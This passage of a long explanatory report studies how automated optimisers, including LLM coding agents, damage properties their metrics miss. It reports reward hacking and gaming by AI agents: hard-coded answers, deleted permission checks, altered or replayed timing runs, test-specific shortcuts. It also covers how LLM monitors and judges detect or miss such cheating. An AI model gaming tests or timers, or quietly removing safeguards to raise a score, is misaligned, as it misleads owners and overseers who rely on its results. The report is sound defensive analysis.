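The engineers using BitsEvolve treat the benchmark itself as a possible source of error. In one trial, run for fun, the benchmark repeatedly computed only the 42nd Fibonacci number, and BitsEvolve produced a function that returned the hard-coded answer 267914296 whenever the input was 42. In a more serious case, it wrote a faster version of a function that combines two lists of tags. The new version was valid, but the engineers did not merge it because they doubted that the benchmark resembled real use. They then recorded the function's inputs in production and used them to build better benchmarks.

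Datadog's work also shows how an optimiser can remove bounds checks safely. The company's programs are in Go, whose compiler inserts a check unless it can prove that an access stays within the array. Engineers restructured one loop so that the compiler could prove this and omit the checks, which contributed to a 25% speedup. BitsEvolve produced the same code after they explained the pattern to it. In the experiment by Shukla and colleagues, GPT-4o removed bounds checks that no compiler had proved unnecessary.

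The account mentions no separate check for security or readability and gives no figures for how often the tests or reviewers reject a variant. Because the company is describing its own product, the account is better evidence of what the engineers look for than of how well the process works.

Another of Datadog's functions cleans up tags that may contain any kind of text, including corrupt data. The engineers found from production records that nearly all the tags were plain ASCII text, so they added a fast path for those, which made the function more than 90% faster. According to Miretskiy and colleagues, this did not sacrifice correctness or safety, and BitsEvolve later found the same solution.

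## Why unmeasured properties degrade

An optimiser is likely to damage an unmeasured property when the property uses some of the time or bytes that the target metric measures, a program that has lost the property still passes the correctness gate, and the search is strong enough to find the saving. The permission check in the 12 ms example met all three conditions. It took 4 ms, no test sent a request from a user without permission, and the optimiser could try deleting any part of the program.

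Most of the cases described so far also met all three, so the table gives the condition that seems to explain each one best.

| Case | Condition that mattered most | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler deletes a key wipe | Gap: the rules of C do not cover memory after a function returns | Hidden cost |
| Chisel deletes tar's protection against "../" in file names | Search: the tool kept deleting until nothing more could go | Hidden cost |
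| A kernel does a 32-bit task in 16 bits | Cost: the longer format doubles the data to move | Hidden cost |
| A ReLU kernel returns its input unchanged | Gap: every test input was positive | Overfitting |
| A Gemini model deletes Pydantic's registration step | Gap: no test pickled an object | Hidden cost |
| A server sends blank text before it starts work | Search: the agent hit on an output that stopped the timer early | False measurement |
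| GPT-4o removes bounds checks | Gap: nothing checked the code between rounds | Hidden cost, if the code became faster |
| A pull request adds a cache | Gap: contributors seldom reported memory use | Hidden cost, if the memory mattered |

Support for this account comes from cases in which one condition was missing. When a programmer wipes a key with a dedicated function such as `explicit_bzero`, the compiler is not allowed to remove the call, even though it takes time to run. In *InferenceBench*, agents could have traded some accuracy for speed but seldom did, perhaps because they explored so little. Deleting comments does not make a program run faster, so an optimiser for speed gains nothing by it, whereas a tool that minimises the size of the source file does gain.

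The conditions do not explain every loss, because some damage comes from errors that bring no benefit. LLVM added a secret-dependent branch to Botan that probably made the code slower, and seven of GPT-4o's 17 rewrites for speed no longer fixed the bug they were meant to fix.

### A proxy that covers only some of what the owner wants

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of this account. A person wants L attributes but gives a machine a proxy that covers only J of them (J < L). Increasing any attribute makes the person better off but uses up a limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum level. The machine starts from the existing state of the world and keeps raising the proxy as far as the resource allows.

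Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not have been final.

The proof relies on the same three conditions: every attribute uses some of the resource (cost), the proxy leaves out some attributes (gap), and the machine finds every available improvement in the proxy (search).

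Reaching the floor need not be bad for the person, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their second theorem sets out when it is. It has two requirements:

1. For any level of value u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u to the person is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
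2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a sufficiently low floor.

If both hold, fully optimising any incomplete proxy ends with a value of u or less, however low u is. Conversely, without compactness, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. Compactness follows if, together with other conditions, each attribute has diminishing returns, so that the benefit of adding more of it, relative to the resource it uses, shrinks towards zero.

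### Ten units of effort

In an invented example, a program's developers have 10 units of effort to divide between speed (x) and safety checks (y), so x + y = 10. The owner values the result at √x + √y, but the optimiser maximises a proxy, √x. The square roots give both attributes diminishing returns. The program starts at x = 2 and y = 8.

| Speed (x) | Checks (y) | Proxy, √x | True value, √x + √y |
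|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises in every row. The true value also rises at first, because the original program was too slow. At x = 2, more effort on speed adds value at a rate of 0.35 per unit, while the loss of checks removes only 0.18 per unit. The two rates are equal at x = 5, and beyond that point each gain in speed removes more value than it adds. The true value is back to its starting level at x = 8 and below it at x = 10. Nearly two-thirds of the fall from the peak happens between x = 9 and x = 10. An owner who tried the program at x = 5 and liked it could not tell from the proxy that further optimisation would make it worse.

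The value never drops below 3.16 here because checks cannot fall below zero. The theorem's much larger losses occur only if an attribute can keep getting worse or its absence greatly reduces the value.

The result also depends on how much the owner values the checks. If checks mattered only a tenth as much, the true value would be √x + 0.1√y. This would rise from 1.70 at the start to 3.16 at x = 10, so the owner would gain from an optimiser that removed every check. The same is true of people who debloat a program to remove an image format they never use.

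In real code, properties often degrade less gradually than this. A partial permission check gives no protection, so an optimiser that deletes a check removes all of its protection in a single step, and there may be no early phase in which the trade is worthwhile.

### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists have studied the same problem in employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. If a factory pays by the piece and cannot easily judge quality, workers may produce more goods of lower quality. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect to teach curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her classes answers to the state tests, which is much like writing the expected outputs into a program.

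Holmström and Milgrom (1991) show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of one task. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a repair contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done without that attention is worthless. The contractor has limited attention and is willing to do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's attention away from the details.

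Whether a bonus does harm depends on how the two tasks interact. If the employer can measure the first task without error and can't measure the second at all, the best bonus rate for the first is

a = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of the measured one, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. When B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best reward rate for the measured task is 1 if the tasks do not interact (C₁₂ = 0), 0.5 if they compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 if doing one makes the other easier and C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5. An employer should therefore reward the measured task more strongly when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier.

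Unlike the contractor, a search program does nothing without a score. A coding agent is more like the contractor, since its training may lead it to keep a safety check that nobody rewards. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use a number λ between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the score, rather than the owner's wishes, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives an unmeasured property only 1 − λ times the weight that the owner gives it.

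In the ten-unit example, suppose speed has the same weight in the score as it has for the owner. An agent with λ = 0.2 would settle at about x = 6.1, with a true value of 4.44, close to the best possible. An agent with λ = 0.5 would settle at x = 8, which would double its starting score but leave the owner exactly as well off as before.

Wang and Huang prove that any such agent puts less effort into unmeasured properties than would be best for the owner. They conclude that reward hacking is structural and that developers cannot remove it as they would a bug. However, the proof compares the agent's result with the ideal program, not with the original, so it does not show that optimisation makes code worse than it was. For example, if the original had x = 9 and y = 1, the agent with λ = 0.5 would move to x = 8 and y = 2, which means adding checks.

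They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate evaluation. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so a testing budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the pairs. But counting pairs this way gives every interaction equal importance, and many may hardly matter.

One objection to using a single overall score to cover everything is that it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single score can in principle rank outcomes perfectly. The ten-unit example supports this, since √x + √y is a single number and an optimiser that maximised it would stop at x = 5. The difficulty is writing a score that includes everything the owner wants.

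### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal under optimisation. All four have parallels in code.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. An optimiser that picks the highest score also favours measurements with lucky errors. Suppose it times 100 equally fast versions of a program, with random errors of about 2%. The best recorded time will typically be about 5% too low, so the optimiser reports an improvement that does not exist. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared many published techniques for improving the code that language models write. In about half the cases, the techniques aimed at efficiency shortened the running time without reducing the instruction count. Noise may explain some of this, although code can also get faster by using memory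 better.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy was reliable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as optimising so hard that the result is no longer typical. A compiler written in the ordinary way that passes a large test suite almost certainly works. The 2,900-line lookup table that Zhao and colleagues found passed the visible tests, but it was so unlike an ordinary compiler that passing was little evidence that it worked. Most hidden degradation is also of this kind. Programmers seldom write a web service that shows private data to anyone who asks, so test authors may not think to check for it.

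*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the goal and the measure. One form is metric manipulation, which changes only the measure, as when a teacher alters grades. Submissions that replaced Nvidia's timing function likewise changed only the measured speed.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed scheme in colonial India that paid for dead cobras and led people to breed them. A model rewarded in training for the speedups it achieves resembles the breeders, because it found a way to earn the reward that its developers hadn't considered. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively,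 but some of the agents that Nvidia tested in 2026 did so.

The same altered timer can therefore count as causal or adversarial, depending on whether one regards the optimiser as its owner's tool or as an agent with its own goal.

### How hard the optimiser searches

A stronger search does not always do more harm. If a faulty timer adds 2 ms to every measurement, the ranking of programs doesn't change, so the optimiser still chooses the fastest one. Wahi uses a similar example to show that an imperfect proxy need not produce a rise followed by a fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a proxy harder always helps, always hurts, or has a single turning point like the one at x = 5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a proxy too simple to be safe for a very capable agent can still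 be useful to a sufficiently limited one.

The harm from optimising a proxy depends largely on how large its errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are rare and optimisation does little harm. If extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among those scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression, from a proxy that optimisation makes useless to one that it makes harmful.

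Two benchmarks illustrate the difference. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, the best shortcut was far faster than any valid result on the affected tasks, so picking the highest speedup would have meant picking a shortcut. In GSO, hacks rarely matched an expert's speed, so the speed requirement removed most of them. This explanation fits both results, but neither study measured the full distribution of errors.

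Kadam provides some evidence that selection can do harm even without training. He had models write several versions of a program and kept the one that ranked best, based largely on static analysis. With both Gemma models he tested, taking more samples made the chosen programs fail more hidden tests. This effect may be specific to one benchmark, HumanEval+, because none of the techniques clearly changed correctness on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained.

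### When faster code is also simpler

Improving one property of a program doesn't always mean worsening another, although the argument so far has assumed it does. Much real code contains waste that can be removed without making anything worse. The formula n(n + 1)/2 is both faster and shorter than the loop it replaces, and GPT-5.5's kernel for GELU saved both time and memory.

In the ten-unit example, a wasteful start would be x = 2 and y = 4, with the other 4 units doing nothing and a true value of 3.41. Moving the wasted effort to speed raises x to 6 and the true value to 4.45 without taking effort from the checks. If the optimiser keeps going after the waste has run out, it takes effort from the checks and ends at 3.16, again below the start. Waste therefore postpones the conflict between speed and checks. Many optimisers stop well before that point, which may be one reason ordinary performance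 work often does no visible damage.

Some properties also improve together. Deleting an unused function makes a download smaller and leaves less code for the next programmer to read. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured property can benefit an unmeasured one, and that this weakens their result but does not invalidate it.

Little published research shows how often improving one property of code worsens another. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, and only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Making a second quality a target also creates a new proxy, which can improve even when the quality itself does not. In Kadam's own tests, feeding static-analysis warnings back to the model reduced the number of warnings, but a language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

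### Fixed rules and trained models

When a compiler deletes code that wipes a key from memory, it is applying a fixed rule, not searching for a weakness. People did the searching years earlier, when they worked out which changes the language permits, so the loss is fairly predictable. Adding tests to the program won't change what the compiler does, but a programmer who knows the rule can write code that the rule doesn't apply to.

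Wang and Huang's model does not cover this case, because it assumes an optimiser that responds to its evaluation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits only loosely, because a compiler stops when it has no more rules to apply, usually well short of the fastest possible program.

Chisel responds to its tests, so it will find almost any gap in the test script that lets it remove code. It does this without any information about what the code is for. Wahi notes that an optimiser can exploit a defect in its evaluation without understanding the defect, by keeping whatever scores well.

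Unlike the other two, a trained model can read a description of the tests, infer what they leave out and write code that works only for the inputs they use, as GPT-5.5 did with its ReLU shortcut. But it may also recognise a bounds check and keep it even though no test requires it, which Chisel would never do. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the model's training and on how much the score rewards a shortcut.

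Wang and Huang conjecture, with an incomplete proof, that sufficiently capable agents might put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, and that adding tests could then stop helping. A compiler or a delta debugger could not put effort into avoiding evaluation.

### Is this misalignment?

Researchers disagree about whether "misalignment" is the right word for a system that has no intentions. Some definitions exclude such systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses Paul Christiano's idea of *intent alignment*, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is "trying to do" what that person wants. A compiler isn't trying to do anything, so the term does not apply to it under this definition.

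*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several broader definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define it by whether a system's goals are undesirable to humans, and Joe Carlsmith by unintended behaviour that results from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung's definition also covers systems that merely optimise an objective function, and depends on whether that function matches the one their designers wanted. Chisel fits this definition awkwardly because it does what its designers wanted, which is to make programs as small as a test script allows. The mismatch is between the script and the wishes of the person who wrote it.

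Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It defines misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent, where a system "knows" something if the reason for the harm is present in the system or its training process. Harm that depends on facts the system never received is a mistake. By this standard, an agent that deletes a permission check could be misaligned, because a capable model can tell what the check does. An agent that removes the currency field from a shop's API response has made a mistake if nobody told it about the supplier's accounting program.

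On some views, "misalignment" can apply to a debloating tool as well as to GPT-5.5. Manheim and Garrabrant write of "simple statistical misalignments" in any algorithm used for optimisation. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) treats something as an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. Wang and Huang similarly require only that a system behaves *as if* it were maximising a score.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) identifies a disadvantage of defining misalignment broadly. If nobody fixes the intention in advance, people can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended, and "misalignment" becomes a name for failure in general. This is less of a problem for GSO, whose prompt required equivalent behaviour before the agent began, so the loss of pickling departed from a stated requirement. An owner who asks only for a smaller script, and later complains that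 it no longer works in older browsers, has a much weaker claim that the optimiser went against the request.

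## How the losses are found and prevented

An owner who receives a faster program can first time it again with a clock the optimiser could not alter, which exposes many false measurements. The table lists the other methods in the order an owner might apply them. Its last column refers to the web service in the first section, whose optimiser saved 4 ms by deleting a permission check.

| Method | False measurement | Overfitting to the tests | Hidden cost | Finds the deleted permission check? |
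|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | only if the output is wrong too | yes, if their inputs differ enough | only if a test covers the property | if a test user lacks permission |
| Differential or property-based testing | only if the output is wrong too | yes, for wrong answers | only if the loss changes the output | if the generated users include some without permission |
| Static analysis | some known tricks | seldom | known types of fault | seldom, without a special rule |
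| Review by a language model | often | often | sometimes | probably, if it sees the old code |
| Human review | often | often | sometimes | probably, if the change is short |
| Trial release with monitoring | yes | yes | only if somebody monitors the property | if somebody counts refusals |

### Tests from a different source

A test suite may be weaker than its owner assumes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in Python projects. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches intended to pass each task's tests, then ran them. A wrong patch passed in 14 of 49 tasks (about 29%), nine on the model's first attempt and five after it saw the logs of its failures. The sample covered only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

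This shows only that an optimiser could beat the tests. For indirect evidence that optimisers do this, Rajan compared the results of 134 systems submitted to the benchmark. After adjusting for difficulty, Rajan found that their success rates averaged 14 percentage points higher (plus or minus about 2) on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35. That margin of error is too narrow, because all the systems attempted the same 49 tasks and their results are therefore not fully independent. The weak tasks may also have been easier in ways that the difficulty ratings missed.

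Held-out tests are the usual remedy, but they added little in *EvilGenie*. The paper hid a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three submissions from Claude Code passed all the hidden tests using shortcuts that do not solve the problem in general.

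Random selection probably explains much of this, because held-out tests drawn from the same suite have the same gaps. If no test in the web service's suite makes a request as a user without permission, holding out a third of the suite cannot reveal the missing permission check. Useful held-out tests have to come from a different source, such as production records, extreme or invalid inputs, or a tester who lists what each user must not be able to do.

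Language models can write extra tests, but many are wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block the known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests failed on the correct solution. One test required an HTML-encoding function to decode characters instead. A judging model that read the tests without running them approved the repairs to 10 of 11 tasks. When Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked as intended.

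Rajan then ran every new test on the correct solution first, and had the model try again if the test failed. This left nine of the 11 tasks with approved repairs, though the judging model still decided whether a test would catch the wrong patch. An optimiser's owner can easily take the same precaution, because the original program supplies the right answers. It also makes sense to write the tests from the original code. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that models wrote less accurate tests after a program's code had changed, even if its behaviour had not.

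### Comparing the old program with the new one

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. Nobody has to write down the expected answers, so a computer can generate thousands of inputs. KernelBench checks GPU kernels this way, comparing their outputs with those of a PyTorch reference.

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tested 3,538 rewrites of short Python programs by six models, including GPT-4o. The prompts asked for faster or simpler code and told the model to return the original if it could not safely change it. The study ran each original and its rewrite on the same 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different output at least once. Rewrites for speed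 and for simplicity changed behaviour about equally often.

Of the 933 rewrites that behaved differently, 202 (22%) passed the benchmark's tests. If all the rewrites that behaved the same also passed, about 7% of passing rewrites changed what the program does. The benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed about the same share as the one with three. None of the six models is among today's strongest, and newer ones may do better.

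The method finds a loss only if the test inputs expose it. Suppose a tester of the web service generates users at random and 10% of them lack permission. Fifty requests then have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of exposing the missing check. If the tester instead copies 1,000 requests from production, where one in 10,000 comes from a user without permission, the chance is about 10%.

Testers can also choose inputs that exercise the changed code. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to do this. The system found a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of the pull requests tested. This is not a fault rate, because many pull requests change behaviour on purpose. A performance change should normally preserve behaviour, so any difference needs an explanation. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a related method to compare models' patches with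 the developers' own, and found some that passed the tests but behaved differently.

Differential testing treats the original program as correct, including its bugs. *Property-based testing* instead checks a general rule, called a property, on many inputs. A generator creates valid inputs, and an oracle decides whether each result breaks the rule. For the web service, the property is that nobody receives data without permission. The generator creates users and records, and the oracle checks each response against the user's permissions. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a rule that no database query built from user input may contain unescaped special characters.

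Models can write these tests too, with mixed results. The survey describes earlier work in which the properties that models wrote were often wrong or trivial, such as a check that a function returns the right type of value. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried two newer systems on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Others had already reported 44 of the bugs, and maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136.

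Both methods normally examine only a program's outputs, so they miss a key left in memory, a running time that depends on a secret, or code that nobody can read. An owner worried about what a compiler has done to the code has to inspect the binary.

### Static analysis before and after

Most large programs already produce many static-analysis warnings, so it helps to scan the code before and after the rewrite and look only at new warnings. This can catch an unsafe memory operation or a password written into the source. It can also flag some code that falsifies measurements, for example by replacing a timing function.

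A deleted safeguard is harder to detect because most rules match bad code rather than missing code. Nothing in the analyser's rules specifies that this particular request needs a permission check. A developer would have to think of that requirement and add a rule for it, such as one that every function returning customer data must first call `check_permission`. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reviewing model found removed or weakened safeguards that Semgrep had missed.

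### Review by a language model

A language model reviewing the code can detect problems that no test triggers and no rule describes. If an optimisation deletes a permission check, showing the model the deleted lines helps, because the finished program may contain no sign that the check existed.

The judge in *EvilGenie* saw only the problem statement and the final solution. On the 145 problems with clear, consistent tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as reward hacking and missed no known cases. On nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two known cases. The comparison includes only 12 real cases of reward hacking, and people did not check most of the unflagged submissions.

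Detectors built for particular tricks are less flexible than general ones. In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) gave agents 498 tasks, each to speed up an operation in a real Python library without breaking the project's tests. Some agents inspected the list of running functions to see whether the benchmark was running their code. Others stored results from one timing run and reused them in the next. The researchers added checks against both tricks.

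Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PerfAgent* that these checks missed a common variant, in which an agent stores the answer and replays it. Some of the kernels that Nvidia rejected did this. It was possible because each evaluation started a fresh process but repeated the operation many times within it. Deng and colleagues added the language-model judge from GSO and kept the original detector because it identified code that behaved differently while being timed.

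On 100 of the tasks, the combined detector labelled 18 fast patches from a simple version of the agent as hacks, and 14 of these stored results in some form. In another patch, the agent sped up printing large arrays in the xarray library by formatting only the first and last rows. The project's tests did not catch this because the shortcut applied only to very large arrays.

These findings seem to disagree about how far to trust a language-model judge because the judges had different jobs. In *EvilGenie*, the judge looked for obvious cheating in short solutions to contest problems. Rajan's judge had the harder task of predicting what a test would do without running it, a question that a computer can settle by running the test. Deng and colleagues showed that a judge can find tricks that a narrow detector was not designed for, but did not measure how many tricks the judge missed. Rajan's figure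 of 14 tasks in 49 concerns the tests themselves, so it would be the same if no agent ever cheated.

Cheating is also harder to detect in larger programs. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench, which involve much larger codebases.

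All these studies looked mainly for cheating, so they provide little evidence of how well a judge finds losses in unmeasured properties. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges tended to dismiss deliberately degraded code as poor engineering, and often called a hack harmless because the user in the transcript had accepted it. A judge could likewise excuse the missing check in the faster web service because the owner merged the code without noticing the problem.

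### How many alarms are right

A judge's usefulness also depends on how common hidden losses are. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 changes pass their tests and 100 of them (5%) have a hidden loss. The judge catches 80% of the bad changes and wrongly flags 10% of the 1,900 good ones. This gives 80 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are correct. Of the 1,730 changes it passes, 20 (about 1.2%) are bad.

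| Judge (invented figures) | Alarms | Correct alarms | Bad changes among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 270 | 80 (30%) | 20 of 1,730 (1.2%) |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 175 | 80 (46%) | 20 of 1,825 (1.1%) |
| Catches 45%, wrongly flags 10% | 235 | 45 (19%) | 55 of 1,765 (3.1%) |

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), each judge gives a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers choose the cut-off at which it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. They set the cut-off separately for each judge and type of task, because judges use different parts of the scale. A stricter cut-off would normally reduce the false alarms but miss more of the bad changes. The table's second row therefore shows a better judge, not the same judge with a different cut-off.

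Even the judge in the first row would be worth using. Reviewers would read 270 changes instead of 2,000, and if they corrected every real fault among them, the share of bad changes would fall from 5% to about 1%. But seven in ten of the flagged changes would be false alarms, so reviewers may stop reading them carefully. Running the judge several times removes some random errors, but doesn't help if it misidentifies the purpose of the missing code every time.

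### Human review and trial release

Reviewers can judge some things that automatic methods measure badly, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code. Ma and colleagues found that agents often replaced library functions for the whole program or added caches shared across a module, while experts made local changes that were easier to maintain. A reviewer may also know that a supplier's software depends on a field that no test reads.

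Human review becomes less reliable as changes get longer. Most reviewers would question a five-line change that deletes a call to `check_permission`, but might miss the same deletion among 2,000 changed lines. In the SysLLMatic study, manual review of the outputs apparently missed a loop that performed a different calculation. It helps to ask for a performance change in small parts and to have someone review any deleted check separately.

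A trial release sends a small share of real requests to the new version while the old one handles the rest. If users' waiting times do not improve, the reported speedup was false or depended on the benchmark. If errors increase, the optimiser may have overfitted to the tests. A deleted permission check causes neither problem, so the owner also has to monitor how many requests the new version refuses.

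Suppose the old version refuses four requests in every 10,000, and the trial handles 10,000 requests without refusing any. Chance would produce this result only about 2% of the time, so it deserves investigation. By then, about four people have probably received data they should not have seen. The owner can avoid this by copying live requests to both versions, comparing their answers and sending users only the old version's. This is differential testing with real inputs, and it works best for requests that only read data, because running a payment twice could charge the customer twice.

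### Adding the property to the search

Bad rewrites are detected after the optimiser has found them, but the owner can also change the search so that it doesn't select them. One way is to optimise for more than one measure, which is called *multi-objective optimisation*. The invented versions below show why it matters how the measures are combined.

| Version | Time | Memory | Refuses users without permission | Time + 0.01 × memory |
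|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 ms | 100 MB | yes | 13.0 |
| Small cache | 8 ms | 140 MB | yes | 9.4 |
| Large cache | 7 ms | 400 MB | yes | 11.0 |
| Badly designed cache | 9 ms | 150 MB | yes | 10.5 |
| Permission check deleted | 8 ms | 100 MB | no | 9.0 |

The last column is a *weighted sum*, and a lower score is better. It prevents the optimiser from using a lot of memory to save a millisecond, but the version without the permission check still scores best. If refusing unauthorised requests is instead a *constraint* that every version must satisfy before it is scored, that version is removed and the small cache has the best score.

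The weight also affects the result. If the owner multiplies memory by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the large cache wins. An owner who cannot decide on a weight can ask for the *Pareto front*, the set of versions that no other version beats on one measure without being worse on another. Among the versions that satisfy the constraint, these are the original, the small cache and the large cache. The badly designed cache is excluded because the small cache is both faster and smaller. The owner then chooses among the three, trading speed against memory explicitly.

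A constraint works well for a property that is either present or absent, such as a permission check. If the property varies by degree, as memory use does, a second metric is better because under a constraint the optimiser could let memory use rise all the way to the limit.

Constraints can make the search for faster code less productive. On GSO, Deng and colleagues added test results to the feedback their simple agent received after each round. The share of correct patches rose from 91.2% to 96.1%, but the share that matched the expert's speed without hacking fell from 29.4% to 20.6%. When the agent also received a profiler's summary of where the program spent its time, correctness stayed at 96.1% and the share matching the expert rose to 39.2%. Each result comes from a single run on 102 tasks, so the differences are uncertain. The results suggest that an optimiser under stricter checks benefits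 from better information about where it can safely save time.

### Protecting the evaluator and limiting the search

The owner can prevent many false measurements by running the tests and timer from copies that the optimiser cannot edit, and by changing the inputs between runs. Deng and colleagues tried a simple version of this by timing only the first repetition, when there is no stored answer to return. The number of hacks fell from 18 to 3. The share of tasks on which the agent appeared to match an expert fell from 62% to 49%, but the share on which it did so without hacks rose from 44% to 46%. Timing a single repetition added less than 3% variation on average. These measures would not protect the permission check, because deleting it does not interfere with the evaluator.

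Limiting the number of candidates gives the optimiser fewer chances to find a gap in the checks. Suppose each candidate has an independent 1% chance of being a harmful rewrite that passes every check and scores better than all the harmless versions. The chance of getting at least one such rewrite is about 10% after ten candidates and 95% after 300.

But a strict limit on the number of rounds also prevents real improvements. In Deng and colleagues' tests on GSO, the average speedup rose from 2.5x after one round to 6.4x after five, while the number of tasks with a failed build or test fell from 53 to 5. The agent received test results and a new profile between rounds. GPT-4o received no such feedback in Shukla and colleagues' experiment, and its programs accumulated vulnerabilities. Limiting how much an optimiser can change between independent checks may therefore be more useful than limiting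 the number of rounds.

### Is every new metric another proxy?

One objection to these remedies is that they repeat the original mistake, since every new metric is also a proxy. The new measure may also give the owner false confidence. If the judge is a language model, comments in the code could lead it to approve a bad change. *EvilGenie* notes that held-out tests are less vulnerable to this.

No list of metrics is complete, but an imperfect check can still help if it misses different problems from the existing checks. A test that sends one request from a user without permission is a very crude measure of security, but it would catch the deleted permission check in the 12 ms example. To pass both the speed test and this one, the optimiser would need faster code that still refuses that user. It could write code that refuses only the user in the test, but that is a much stranger change than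 deleting a line, and a reviewer is more likely to notice it.

This defence is weaker when the checks share a blind spot. Two language models trained on similar data may overlook the same fault, and ten test suites written from one specification may all omit the same customer's needs. Because of Goodhart's law, the owner should also keep some checks out of the optimisation loop and use them only to audit finished versions. If the auditor repeatedly sends failures back to the optimiser and accepts the first version that passes, the audit has become part of the correctness gate, and the owner needs a new audit.

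## How often it happens

Published estimates of how often automated optimisation produces a misleading gain range from under 1% to 100%, mainly because researchers count different things. The highest figure from a large study, 73.8%, comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which researchers at Weco AI, a developer of AI research agents, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop.

### Kernels that are fast only on their own

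The researchers gave agents a public score to improve and checked the results against a hidden one. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the public score was the kernel's speedup when it ran alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems from programming contests, the public score covered a few test cases and the hidden score covered all of them.

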